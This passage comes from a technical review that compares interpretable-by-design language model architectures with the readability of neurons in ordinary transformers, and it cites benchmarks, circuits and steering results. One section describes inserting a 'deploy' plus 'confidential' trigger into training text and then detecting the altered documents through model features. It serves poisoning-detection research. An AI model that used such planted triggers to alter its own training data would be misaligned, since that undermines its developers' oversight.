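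The absorption result stands out, especially because Karvonen and colleagues had found Matryoshka SAEs to be the best of seven kinds on this test. A likely reason is that an SAE absorbs the mammal feature by turning the pig feature's direction towards it, whereas the ParityTransformer's directions are fixed. Fixed directions may not prevent absorption entirely. The MLP could learn to treat "pig" as implying "mammal" and leave the mammal feature inactive, and the test would miss this because no direction would have changed.

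**Causal edits.** The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits than the SAEs on all three tasks. In one task, the prompt is "The nurse said that", and the model gives "she" a higher probability than "he". The edits aim to reverse this by moving a few features towards their values in "The doctor said that". The other two tasks involve working out who receives an object and completing the year a war ended. Mack and colleagues made one, two or four edits per prompt, each time choosing the change that brought the hidden state closest to the target.

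This looks like the best evidence for the design, but the setup favoured it in two ways. First, one edit to the ParityTransformer could swap an active feature for another, whereas the same swap in an SAE took two edits. The second, more worrying, is the choice of layer. The team edited each model at the layer where the MLP (or attention, for the task about who receives an object) had the most influence, judged by replacing activity at every position in the sentence. For the pronoun and year tasks, that was layer 6 or 10 in the ParityTransformer but layer 1 in the dense model. The edits, however, changed only the final position. So early in the dense model, little information about the nurse may have reached "that", leaving even an excellent SAE little to edit. On the remaining task, the team edited both models at layer 11, and the ParityTransformer's advantage was smallest. Mack and colleagues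 attribute this to the task's reliance on attention, which is also plausible.

**Steering.** Mack and colleagues steered each model towards 100 simple concepts, such as religion or space, and had a language model rate the results from 0 to 2. The ParityTransformer's best average score for expressing the concept was about 0.23, and the SAE's was about 0.18. Both are poor, since the judge's instructions reserve 0.5 for "very subtle hints". But the ParityTransformer's text stayed more fluent as steering got stronger. The researchers suggest that later feature layers filter out the unnatural side effects of steering. They steered the ParityTransformer at many layers and the dense model at only one, because they found that each worked best that way. The two models therefore differ in steering method as well as in features.

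**Finding altered training text.** In a final experiment, Mack and colleagues further trained the small ParityTransformer on text in which they had inserted "deploy" followed by "confidential" in 1,024 places. They then used the model's features to search 12,900 documents for the 100 altered ones. This test has a known correct answer, unlike Steerling's similarity search. The ParityTransformer's own features did about as well as those of SAEs trained on the same model, and using them avoids having to train an SAE for every layer. Precision was low for both, and an ordinary text search for "deploy" would have found all 100 documents.

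## Sparse neurons and small experts: Sparse Transformer, Monet and MoE-X

The ParityTransformer computes its feature directions from a formula. In other designs, training determines what each unit responds to, as in an ordinary transformer, but only a few units act on each token. The units are either neurons or small MLPs called experts, which a component called a router selects for each token.

### Softmax linear units

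Anthropic tried a mild form of this in 2022. In an ordinary MLP, a neuron's output depends only on its own input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, made the neurons in a layer compete. They multiplied each neuron's input by its softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

In a layer of four neurons, inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0 come out almost unchanged, but inputs of 1, 1, 1 and 1 each shrink to a quarter. The layer therefore preserves a feature that has its own neuron and weakens one spread over many neurons.

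On its own, this change made a model perform like an ordinary one 30–50% smaller, and the drop was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues removed this drop by adding a step that rescales the layer's output to a standard size. Models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

But rescaling can also restore the faded features. One researcher checked this by sorting about a thousand passages that activated a neuron for "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after rescaling than before. The check was informal and not blinded, but it is consistent with the performance penalty disappearing once the model had a way to let spread-out features through. These features act as an undeclared residual channel, and anyone who looked only at the neurons before rescaling would miss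 them.

SoLU neurons were clearly easier to interpret than ordinary ones in all but the largest model. Team members looked at the strongest activations of 60 neurons per model, without knowing which model each neuron came from, and judged whether one idea explained at least 80% of those activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons passed, compared with 35% of ordinary ones. At 50 billion parameters, 42% of SoLU neurons and 33% of ordinary ones passed, a difference of about five neurons, which could be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated ideas, which take longer than a minute or two to recognise. They later became more pessimistic about the test, because a neuron can seem to represent one idea when it fires strongly and still respond to other things when it fires weakly.

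### Eight active neurons

The Sparse Transformer, from October 2026, sets a hard limit instead. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, use this MLP:

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

V_in gives every neuron a score, and TopK keeps the K highest positive scores and sets the rest to zero. The output is then a sum of at most K stored vectors, one for each neuron whose score was kept.

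The team trained 35 tiny models, each on about 4.9 billion tokens, using only TinyStories. All have five layers and a hidden state of 256 numbers, but they differ in K and width. A width of M means 256 × M neurons per layer. The main model has K = 8 and M = 32, or 8,192 neurons per layer.

To score readability, GPT-4o-mini described 100 neurons from their strongest passages, then used each description to tell ten activating passages from ten others.

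| Model | Neurons per layer | Active per token | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, narrow | 256 | no limit | 0.565 |
| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Korznikov and colleagues call this a 43% improvement over the ordinary model with the same loss. That understates the difference because guessing scores 0.5, so the sparse model is 0.366 above chance and the ordinary one 0.105. Comparison with the equally wide ordinary model shows that most of the gain comes from limiting active neurons rather than from width. As in other description tests, some descriptions that pass may be too broad.

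The team scored only one of its 28 sparse models for readability, so there is no evidence yet on whether readability changes with width, sparsity or size. The team has published all 28, so anyone could test this.

### Trading width for sparsity

The 35 models do show how loss depends on width and sparsity. The team fitted

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

which accounts for 94% of the variation. The exponents give the exchange rate between the two. If K falls by some factor, M has to rise by that factor to the power 0.015/0.038, or about 0.4, to keep the loss the same. Cutting K from 64 to 8 is an eightfold reduction, so it takes 8^0.4, or about 2.3, times as many neurons to make up for it. Korznikov and colleagues see this as a path to larger readable models.

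The trade-off is less favourable when the starting point is an ordinary model. The main sparse model needs eight times as many neurons per layer (8,192 rather than 1,024) to match an ordinary model's loss. Excluding the vocabulary vectors, it has nearly six times as many parameters, and it trained on the same amount of text, so code that also processes the zeros would use nearly six times the compute. Code that skipped the inactive neurons would use less, but it would still have to score all 8,192 to find the top eight.

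The formula is also too rough for fine comparisons. It predicts a loss of 1.44 for the main model, which reached 1.466. That error is more than half the effect the formula attributes to cutting K from 64 to 8. And width can't grow indefinitely, because neurons start to go unused. At M = 64 and K = 8, about 23% of them almost never fired, compared with 3.5% in the main model.

### A model with known parts

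The main model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98 after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". A search found 11 neurons that preserve 95% of this probability when every other neuron is set to zero. Deleting those 11 from the full model cuts the probability to about a fifth. One of them responds to hunger, and setting it to a strongly negative value makes unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. The same search on 15 more prompts found circuits of at most 50 neurons that met the same standard for 14 of them, with a median of 12 neurons.

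These circuits contain only MLP neurons, so they don't explain what attention does. The search also sets the deleted neurons to zero, as Drori's pruning did, so some of the circuits may work differently from the full model.

Researchers can also use the model to test post-hoc methods against a known answer, because each layer's output is a sum of a few known vectors. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on one layer's output and gave it the correct numbers of total and active features. The average cosine similarity between a true vector and the nearest SAE direction was only 0.465. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. This is a good argument for building features in, because the SAE did poorly even under favorable conditions that wouldn't exist with a real model.

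The team also trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each neuron in the ordinary layer drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, and one mixed body parts with expressions of time, as expected under superposition.

### 262,144 experts from 1,024 parts

A mixture-of-experts layer contains several MLPs, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Developers usually do this to save compute, because a model can then have many more parameters than it uses on any one token. Routing also avoids the need to score every neuron, which is a problem for the Sparse Transformer. But with only 8 or 64 experts in a layer, each expert must handle many unrelated subjects.

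Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) raise the number of experts to 262,144 per layer in *Monet* (Mixture of Monosemantic Experts for Transformers). Storing so many experts separately takes a lot of memory. The researchers calculate that an earlier design, PEER, would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer for a million experts, even though each expert has a single neuron.

Monet instead builds its experts from interchangeable halves. Each layer stores 512 input matrices U and 512 output matrices V, and any pair makes an expert:

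E_ij(x) = V_j · σ(U_i · x)

Here σ is the nonlinear function, and the formula omits some constant terms. A layer needs only 1,024 parts to form 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. Doubling the number of parts would quadruple the number of experts.

One router picks the input halves, another picks the output halves, and an expert's weight is the product of its two scores. Experts therefore can't be selected independently. If the routers pick input halves 3 and 7 and output halves 20 and 41, all four combinations become active, even if only two are useful for the token. Each layer makes several such selections at once, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Each half also belongs to 512 experts, so training can't adjust one expert without affecting others. A second version instead divides each expert's neurons between the two halves.

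Park and colleagues trained both versions at three sizes, along with slightly smaller ordinary models, on 100 billion tokens each. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks, with zero or five worked examples in the prompt.

| Parameters, ordinary and Monet | Worked examples | Ordinary (%) | Monet, input and output halves (%) | Monet, lengthwise halves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770M and 850M | 0 | 46.3 | 44.6 | 45.3 |
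| | 5 | 49.2 | 46.6 | 48.5 |
| 1.3B and 1.4B | 0 | 48.4 | 46.3 | 47.8 |
| | 5 | 51.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| 3.8B and 4.1B | 0 | 52.0 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| | 5 | 56.7 | 53.5 | 55.0 |

The lengthwise version is consistently better and trails the ordinary models by 0.6 to 1.7 points. With five examples in the prompt, the gap is widest at the largest size, but without examples it shows no clear trend with size. A rough interpolation between the ordinary models suggests that the 4.1-billion-parameter version performs like an ordinary model with 2.6 to 2.9 billion parameters. This implies a compute multiplier of around 1.5, far below those of the ParityTransformer and weight-sparse models, although benchmark averages give noisier estimates than losses do.

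### Deleting experts by subject

If each expert holds one kind of knowledge, deleting the chemistry experts should reduce accuracy only on chemistry. Park and colleagues tested this on the 14 subject areas of MMLU. They assigned an expert to a subject if the router's probability of using it there was at least twice as high as for any other subject. Deleting a subject's experts lowered accuracy on that subject by 2.7 points on average and on the others by only 0.2. Accuracy fell most on chemistry, by 5.5 points, while on law it fell by 0.8.

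Deleting a subject's experts from Monet had a precise but weak effect. At 1.4 billion parameters, Monet scores about 35% on MMLU, ten points above chance, and the average deletion removed roughly a quarter of that margin. Suppressing a subject's neurons in an ordinary model did more damage to other subjects, but that test suppressed 6% of the neurons for each subject, compared with only 2.2% of the experts in Monet.

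The results for programming languages are stronger. In a version trained on code, deleting the Python experts lowered the share of Python problems the model solved within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points, while scores for five other languages fell by 1.1 points on average. JavaScript had the smallest drop when its own experts were deleted, at 9.1 points. But programming languages differ in surface syntax, so a router could separate them more easily than economics and business.

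The team also deleted the experts whose use correlated most with toxic text. Removing 4.1% of experts cut the probability of a toxic continuation on toxic prompts from 93% to 77%, with no change in average benchmark accuracy. Removing 14.4% cut the probability to 56% and lowered benchmark accuracy by about one point.

All these deletions act on groups of experts. For individual experts, Park and colleagues give selected examples, such as one that responds to US states and a pair that separates "Bay Area" from "Bayesian". They also had a tuned Monet describe its own experts, and the descriptions of one that fires on "cartilage" included a transparent membrane and the outer layer of cells. They acknowledge that nobody has yet scored such descriptions. The examples come from both the 1.4-billion-parameter and 4.1-billion-parameter models, but without scores they can't show whether experts became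 easier or harder to interpret as the model grew.

### Routing to the quietest expert

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoE-X, a design with a small number of experts whose neurons are meant to be readable. Each layer has eight experts and uses two of them on each token. Together, the experts form one very wide MLP in which all the neurons of the unused experts are zero. MoE-X makes the active experts sparser by using ReLU as the activation function, and it also changes how the router chooses experts.

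An ordinary router learns to pick the experts that help prediction most. The MoE-X router picks those in which it expects the fewest neurons to fire. Counting them would mean running every expert, so the router estimates the number. It treats an expert's input weights as draws from a bell curve and uses their averages and spreads to work out the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the neurons' inputs for the current token. The expected share of neurons that fire is

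Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose σ is 1 for two experts with 2,048 neurons each. If μ is −1 for one of them, about 16% of its neurons should fire, or 325. If μ is −2 for the other, the estimate is 2.3%, or 47, so the router prefers that one. In the team's tests, the estimates tracked the actual counts closely. Taken alone, the rule would favour an expert in which nothing fires, so the prediction loss and a term that balances the use of experts have to prevent this.

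Most of the tests use chess, where the moves so far determine the position of every piece, so researchers can check what a feature tracks. For each property of the board, such as a knight on a particular square, they find the feature that predicts it best. Coverage is the average F1 score of these best features, and reconstruction measures how well the features together recover the board.

| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
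|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, GPT-2 style | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, input and output halves | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, lengthwise halves | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Switch Transformer, an ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Yang and colleagues, who developed the competing MoE-X, ran a small chess experiment in which SoLU and both versions of Monet scored below the ordinary model on readability. The researchers suspect that Monet's linked routing scores stop its experts from working independently. The experiment doesn't establish how readable Monet is on text, but it is the only direct comparison of these designs.

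Much of MoE-X's result comes from using a mixture of experts, since an ordinary mixture of experts has almost the same coverage. Switching to ReLU raises reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829, and the new routing rule adds only another 0.011. The comparison also matches models by active parameters, so the experts contain 16,384 neurons in total and the dense model 4,096. Four times as many candidate neurons should raise coverage even if no individual neuron is easier to interpret.

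The small and medium MoE-X language models have 180 and 555 million active parameters. Both had lower perplexity than GPT-2 models with 124 and 354 million parameters, but the Switch Transformer is a fairer comparison because it has the same number of active parameters. On one collection of web text, MoE-X's loss was 0.06 nats higher than the Switch Transformer's at the small size and 0.04 lower at the medium size. Results on three other texts were mixed, so making the model readable seems to reduce performance little at these sizes.

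MoE-X has readability scores at more than one size. In chess, both scores rose as the number of active experts increased from one to four. On text, descriptions of 1,000 random neurons were about as accurate for the small model as for an SAE on GPT-2 Small, and more accurate for the medium model. This is encouraging, but two sizes of text model are limited evidence of a trend. The SAE was also a weak baseline, since substituting its reconstruction raised GPT-2's loss by about 0.33 nats on the web text.

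### Meanings in combinations

Limiting the number of active units doesn't stop a model from storing meanings in combinations of them. *Interpretable by Construction* is a developer's progress report on building small-expert models based on PEER and Monet. A commenter warned that one unit alone could mean "dog", another alone "cat", and both together "bird". Someone who read each unit separately would miss the meaning "bird". The developer's models allow up to 12 active experts per layer at each position, which is enough for many such combinations.

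The developer proposed checking whether pairs of experts fire together more often than expected from their separate firing rates. The results would be hard to interpret, because readable units for "tea" and "cup" would also fire together often. The developer has so far trained only models with under a billion parameters and says that it has not been shown that each expert has a single meaning.

Studies of much larger, ordinary mixtures of experts disagree about whether single experts are interpretable. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that neurons inside experts were less polysemantic than those of dense models, especially when the router used a small share of the experts. They also describe whole experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, found that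 single experts in six models of 7 to 106 billion parameters responded to unrelated things, while a token's path through the experts of successive layers had a clear meaning. But nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion paths. Each path is therefore very narrow, which makes it less surprising that the tokens on it have something in common.

### Concentrated circuits, unchanged neurons

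The Sparse Transformer has both small circuits and readable neurons, but one can improve without the other. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (September 2026), Ranka, Pandere and D'souza reported an example in image classifiers. They arranged a transformer's units on an imaginary grid and penalised differences between neighbours' weights, which tends to group similar units together.

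For each kind of image, the researchers found the 16 most active neurons and copied their values into the model while it processed a different kind. They then compared how much this changed the output with the effect of copying 16 random neurons. The chosen neurons had 1.68 times the effect of random ones in the ordinary model and 2.79 times with the strongest penalty. But the neurons became no more selective. Their average score for responding to a single class went from 0.234 to 0.236, where 1 is perfectly selective. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%.

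The selectivity score is coarse, though, since it would miss a neuron that responds to one texture across many classes. Model size also seems to matter, since the ratio never rose above 1.42 in a smaller model. But that model also differed in depth, width and training, and Ranka and colleagues ran it only once at each setting. They list language models as future work.

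## Ordinary transformers as the comparison

How much an interpretable design adds depends on how interpretable the model would have been without it. The usual view is that neurons in ordinary transformers are mostly polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. This is why many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and some developers to special architectures. Since October 2025, several groups have argued that this view is too pessimistic. If they are right, any transformer already has some of the interpretability that the special architectures offer.

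### Neurons on the SAE tests

An MLP works much like an SAE. Each neuron has an activation and a fixed output vector, and the layer adds up the vectors weighted by the activations. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies the SAEBench metrics directly to the neurons of five models, from Pythia-70M to Gemma-2-9B, and compares them with published SAEs. It also tests a version that keeps only the ten strongest neurons for each token. The table shows results for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with neurons from a model with random parameters in the last column.

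| Test | SAE | All neurons | Ten strongest neurons | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.699 | 1 | 0.160 | 1 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |

The neurons score close to the SAE, but the untrained model doesn't score much lower. On descriptions, ordinary neurons score only 0.03 higher than the untrained model. Keeping the ten strongest neurons brings the score almost level with the SAE's, but those ten explain just 16% of the variance in the layer's output. The published error ranges for descriptions are several times wider than any of these gaps, so the test may be too noisy to separate the methods.

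The perfect absorption score means little, since an untrained model gets almost the same score. This also makes the ParityTransformer's 0.01 somewhat less impressive than it looked next to the SAEs' scores.

The RAVEL test also gave neither side an advantage. Edits changed the intended fact about 0.2% of the time with the SAE and 1.2% with neurons. Both left other facts unchanged more than 95% of the time, which is easy when an edit changes almost nothing. The SAE's clearest lead was on spurious correlation removal, one of the two tests that Chanin recommends dropping.

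One of the researchers read the ten passages that most strongly activated each of 200 units, without being told where the units came from. The researcher found a clear pattern in 14 of 50 ordinary neurons, 15 of 50 SAE features and 27 of 50 transcoder features, though many of the additional transcoder features responded to surface details such as a single word or punctuation. Neurons were "nearly as interpretable" as SAE features in this check, but the researcher found no clear pattern in about 70% of either group.

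### Small circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, revisited the comparison between SAE features and neurons. In the Pythia-70M experiment on subject-verb agreement, about 100 SAE features had done better than roughly 1,500 neurons. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier work of this kind treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons, but each of those coordinates mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately before the mixing, so training is more likely to give separate roles to the neurons than to the output coordinates.

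Using neurons as the units of a circuit made circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each unit's influence then made them about as small as circuits built from SAE features. About 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and deleting them removed nearly all of it. Unlike an SAE circuit, this circuit has no reconstruction error.

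The sentences came from simple templates, and a small circuit can still consist of neurons that nobody understands. But in a second task, where the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from the city to the state. Steering those groups changed the model's answer.

### Goodfire's "already clean" argument

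*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) makes a much stronger claim. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce some of the best-known evidence for polysemantic neurons and now argues that the field, Cammarata included, misread it.

Superposition implies that a neuron can have an arbitrary mixture of meanings. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures instead come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one role and takes on related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only its final state would call it polysemantic.

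The most famous polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now believes the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

This kind of explanation is risky, because most pairs of things have something in common if one looks hard enough. The training history of the "iy" neuron is better evidence, since it shows one meaning developing from another. The neuron for body parts and expressions of time in the Sparse Transformer experiments counts against the explanation, since it is hard to see how either meaning developed from the other. But its layer learned to imitate another layer rather than to predict text, so it isn't a direct counterexample.

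The essay's most direct evidence on whether transparency requires a trade-off comes from its experiments on image models. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with the same size and training data, but with architectural changes that other developers had introduced to help deep layers learn. After that, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. Smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had a separate neuron for each kind. If the same held for language models, ordinary engineering would make them readable without extra compute.

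The evidence is less complete for language models. Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate "poles". Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B led Cammarata to estimate that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Mack and colleagues also counted the two signs of each ParityTransformer feature separately. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. Goodfire's more detailed study in November examined a much smaller model, so the evidence for the largest models still comes mainly from Cammarata's audits.

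### Why 28% and 90% can both be reported

Estimates of how many ordinary neurons are interpretable vary widely. In 2023, an OpenAI project found that about 1.7% were. A human check by Ye and colleagues put the share at 28%, and Anthropic's SoLU study found about a third of the ordinary neurons it sampled interpretable, even in a model with 50 billion parameters.

The audits differ in their methods as well as in the models they study. Some combine a neuron's positive and negative activations, which can make two clear meanings look incoherent. Many look only at the text before the neuron fires, so they can miss a pattern in what comes next. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose other activations seemed unrelated until it became clear that they usually came just before the word "boat".

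Shone and Dunlap (2026) give a similar example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel of John, and in both cases it pushes the model towards "John". An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

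This helps explain how a neuron can look incoherent from its inputs and still have a clear effect. It also raises the score by changing what is measured, since a neuron that adds "John" in two unrelated situations counts as having one role. That is reasonable for learning what the neuron does to the output, but less reasonable for inferring what the text is about when the neuron fires. Cammarata accepts that the exact percentage depends on such choices and on how many weak activations one includes.

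### What Goodfire measured

The November study, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, replaces some of these judgements with tests of prediction. It uses Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts in which each neuron computes

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the layer's input, g and u are the neuron's two input vectors, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The neuron multiplies its output vector by the activation and adds the result to the hidden state. Because u · x can be negative, the neuron can also subtract that vector, so its positive and negative activations may need separate descriptions.

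When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each forward pass, the loss rose by 2.9%. They call the effect modest, but making up for it would take about 1.6 times as much training compute if the loss exponent from Steerling's next-token models applied here. Still, the result partly answers the worry about weak activations that made Elhage and colleagues doubt their SoLU ratings, because what those activations mean matters less if the model can do nearly as well without them.

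For a neuron's important activations, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused them and which later ones used the result, then grouped similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The analysis includes a set of random directions as a control, because if the method found one tidy role for any direction in the hidden state, its results would not show anything special about neurons.

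AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is the easy form of the test, which an overly broad description can pass.

The simulation test is harder. A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation at every token, and the researchers replaced the real values with these predictions. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from deleting the neuron. The model also wrote new passages that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Writing such a passage requires a description that identifies a cause of the neuron's activity, although the description can still be incomplete.

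### Replies and a test across 23 models

The *Media Monitor* summary also includes reactions to the October essay. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it greatly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. These reactions came before the November study, which addresses Potts's criticism better than Hilton's, because even a description of every neuron would not explain how neurons together produce a plan or an argument.

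The LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a different concern, about which prompts researchers use. The choice matters because researchers took up interpretability research partly to explain and anticipate behaviour in unforeseen situations. For example, a description of the Colorado neuron that said only "Colorado" would pass most tests on ordinary text but fail in the rare passage about a tornado.

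The most detailed reply is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which reports the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group capped the rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

| Dense family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
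| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose about 20-fold. Ordinary models therefore become harder to read with scale if the goal is to account for a whole prediction, although a single neuron may be just as clear in a large model.

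These counts are the numbers of neurons needed to nearly preserve the model's predictions across ordinary text. Far fewer are needed for a narrow task such as choosing between "is" and "are", as the 200-neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B show.

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure depends on what one counts. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is active on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings this down to 12% for the same rise in loss, so the correction weakens the headline number without overturning it.

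The router may also account for some of the clarity. In two other mixtures of experts, neurons seemed selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on which token is being processed.

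### Readable units with misleading connections

A model can be hard to read even when its units are readable, because a large weight between two units may serve no purpose. Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic demonstrated this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026).

The clearest case involves only tokens, whose meanings are undisputed. The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". One influence on that prediction is the direct path from the input token to the logits. On this path, the connection from "IN" to any candidate token is the dot product of two stored vectors, which Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight. The largest virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

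The model has this connection because it can't set each virtual weight separately. Its 4,096 input tokens and 4,096 possible outputs form about 16.8 million pairs, each with a virtual weight, but the vectors that determine those weights contain only about 2.1 million numbers. Adjusting the vector for "IN" to favour "E" therefore also changes the connections from "IN" to thousands of other tokens. An interference weight is a virtual weight that arises this way and is irrelevant or harmful.

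To separate useful connections from interference, the researchers scored each virtual weight in two ways. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the output, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a)

Here, a is the vector of the weight's contributions to each logit, and the variance counts each token in proportion to its probability p. If one weight adds 3 to the logit of a token with probability 0.0001, and another adds 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.3, the first scores about 0.00045 and the second 0.105, over 200 times as much. Similarly, "utions" is rarely plausible after "IN", so its large weight has little effect.

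For the MLP, the researchers used the features of a transcoder instead of neurons. One feature responded mainly to word endings in French and other European languages, yet its largest weights connected it to Arabic script. Another feature, for Chinese text, had the large weights one would expect. Weight size is therefore an unreliable guide to which connections matter, and a reader has to run the model on text to find out.

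The model was still complex without the interference. Writing out every virtual weight turned the one-layer model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections. Deleting the least effective 70% of these connections raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. Deleting 85% raised it by 0.07 nats and still left about 50 million connections.

Turner and colleagues suspect that other units would give a sparser description, and some of their transcoder features were polysemantic. They also stopped training while the loss was still falling. These limits affect the totals more than the example of "IN", which doesn't depend on the transcoder. An earlier note in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, looked at a toy version of the problem and suggested that analysing a network as a whole may depend on whether researchers can ignore interference weights.

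All of this is consistent with the claim that neurons are readable. Cammarata disputes that networks pack unrelated concepts into neurons, while Turner and colleagues show that connections interfere with one another when they share a narrow hidden state. Goodfire's study avoids most of this difficulty by tracing influences as the model processes actual passages instead of reading the weights, but it doesn't show which of the untested connections would matter on unfamiliar text.

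### What a special design still has to offer

If most neurons in ordinary models are as readable as Goodfire believes, developers would have to justify a special architecture by showing that its units are clearer than neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss, not just that they have clear meanings. Mack and colleagues compared the ParityTransformer with SAEs but not with neurons. The ordinary model also has a compute multiplier of 1, and describing its neurons is separate work that doesn't slow training.

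Better control would not be an obvious reason to choose an interpretable-by-design model either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that steering open models through their neurons worked about as well as trained methods, though neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on examples.

Interpretable-by-design models would still have one advantage, a guarantee about what the computation uses. Ordinary neurons are part of the computation too, but an ordinary transformer doesn't have to rely only on the strong, readable activations. The MLPs in the 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer receive only 48 features in each of 24 blocks, or 1,152 per token. The smallest Gemma 3 needs about 14,000 neurons per token, though it has only a fifth as many parameters. The comparison is rough, because the ParityTransformer's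 own MLP neurons are dense and information can bypass its feature layers. Steerling-8B and PRISM give a weaker guarantee, since their residual channels also reach the output.

Fixed labels are another advantage. A Steerling-8B user can look up "hot drinks" in a list that existed before training, while a user of an ordinary model has to search the neuron descriptions and may find ten candidates or none. The third advantage is simpler connections. Only the weight-sparse models provide these throughout the network, and they require by far the most compute. The interference results make this advantage more valuable because they show that readable neurons alone would not simplify the connections.

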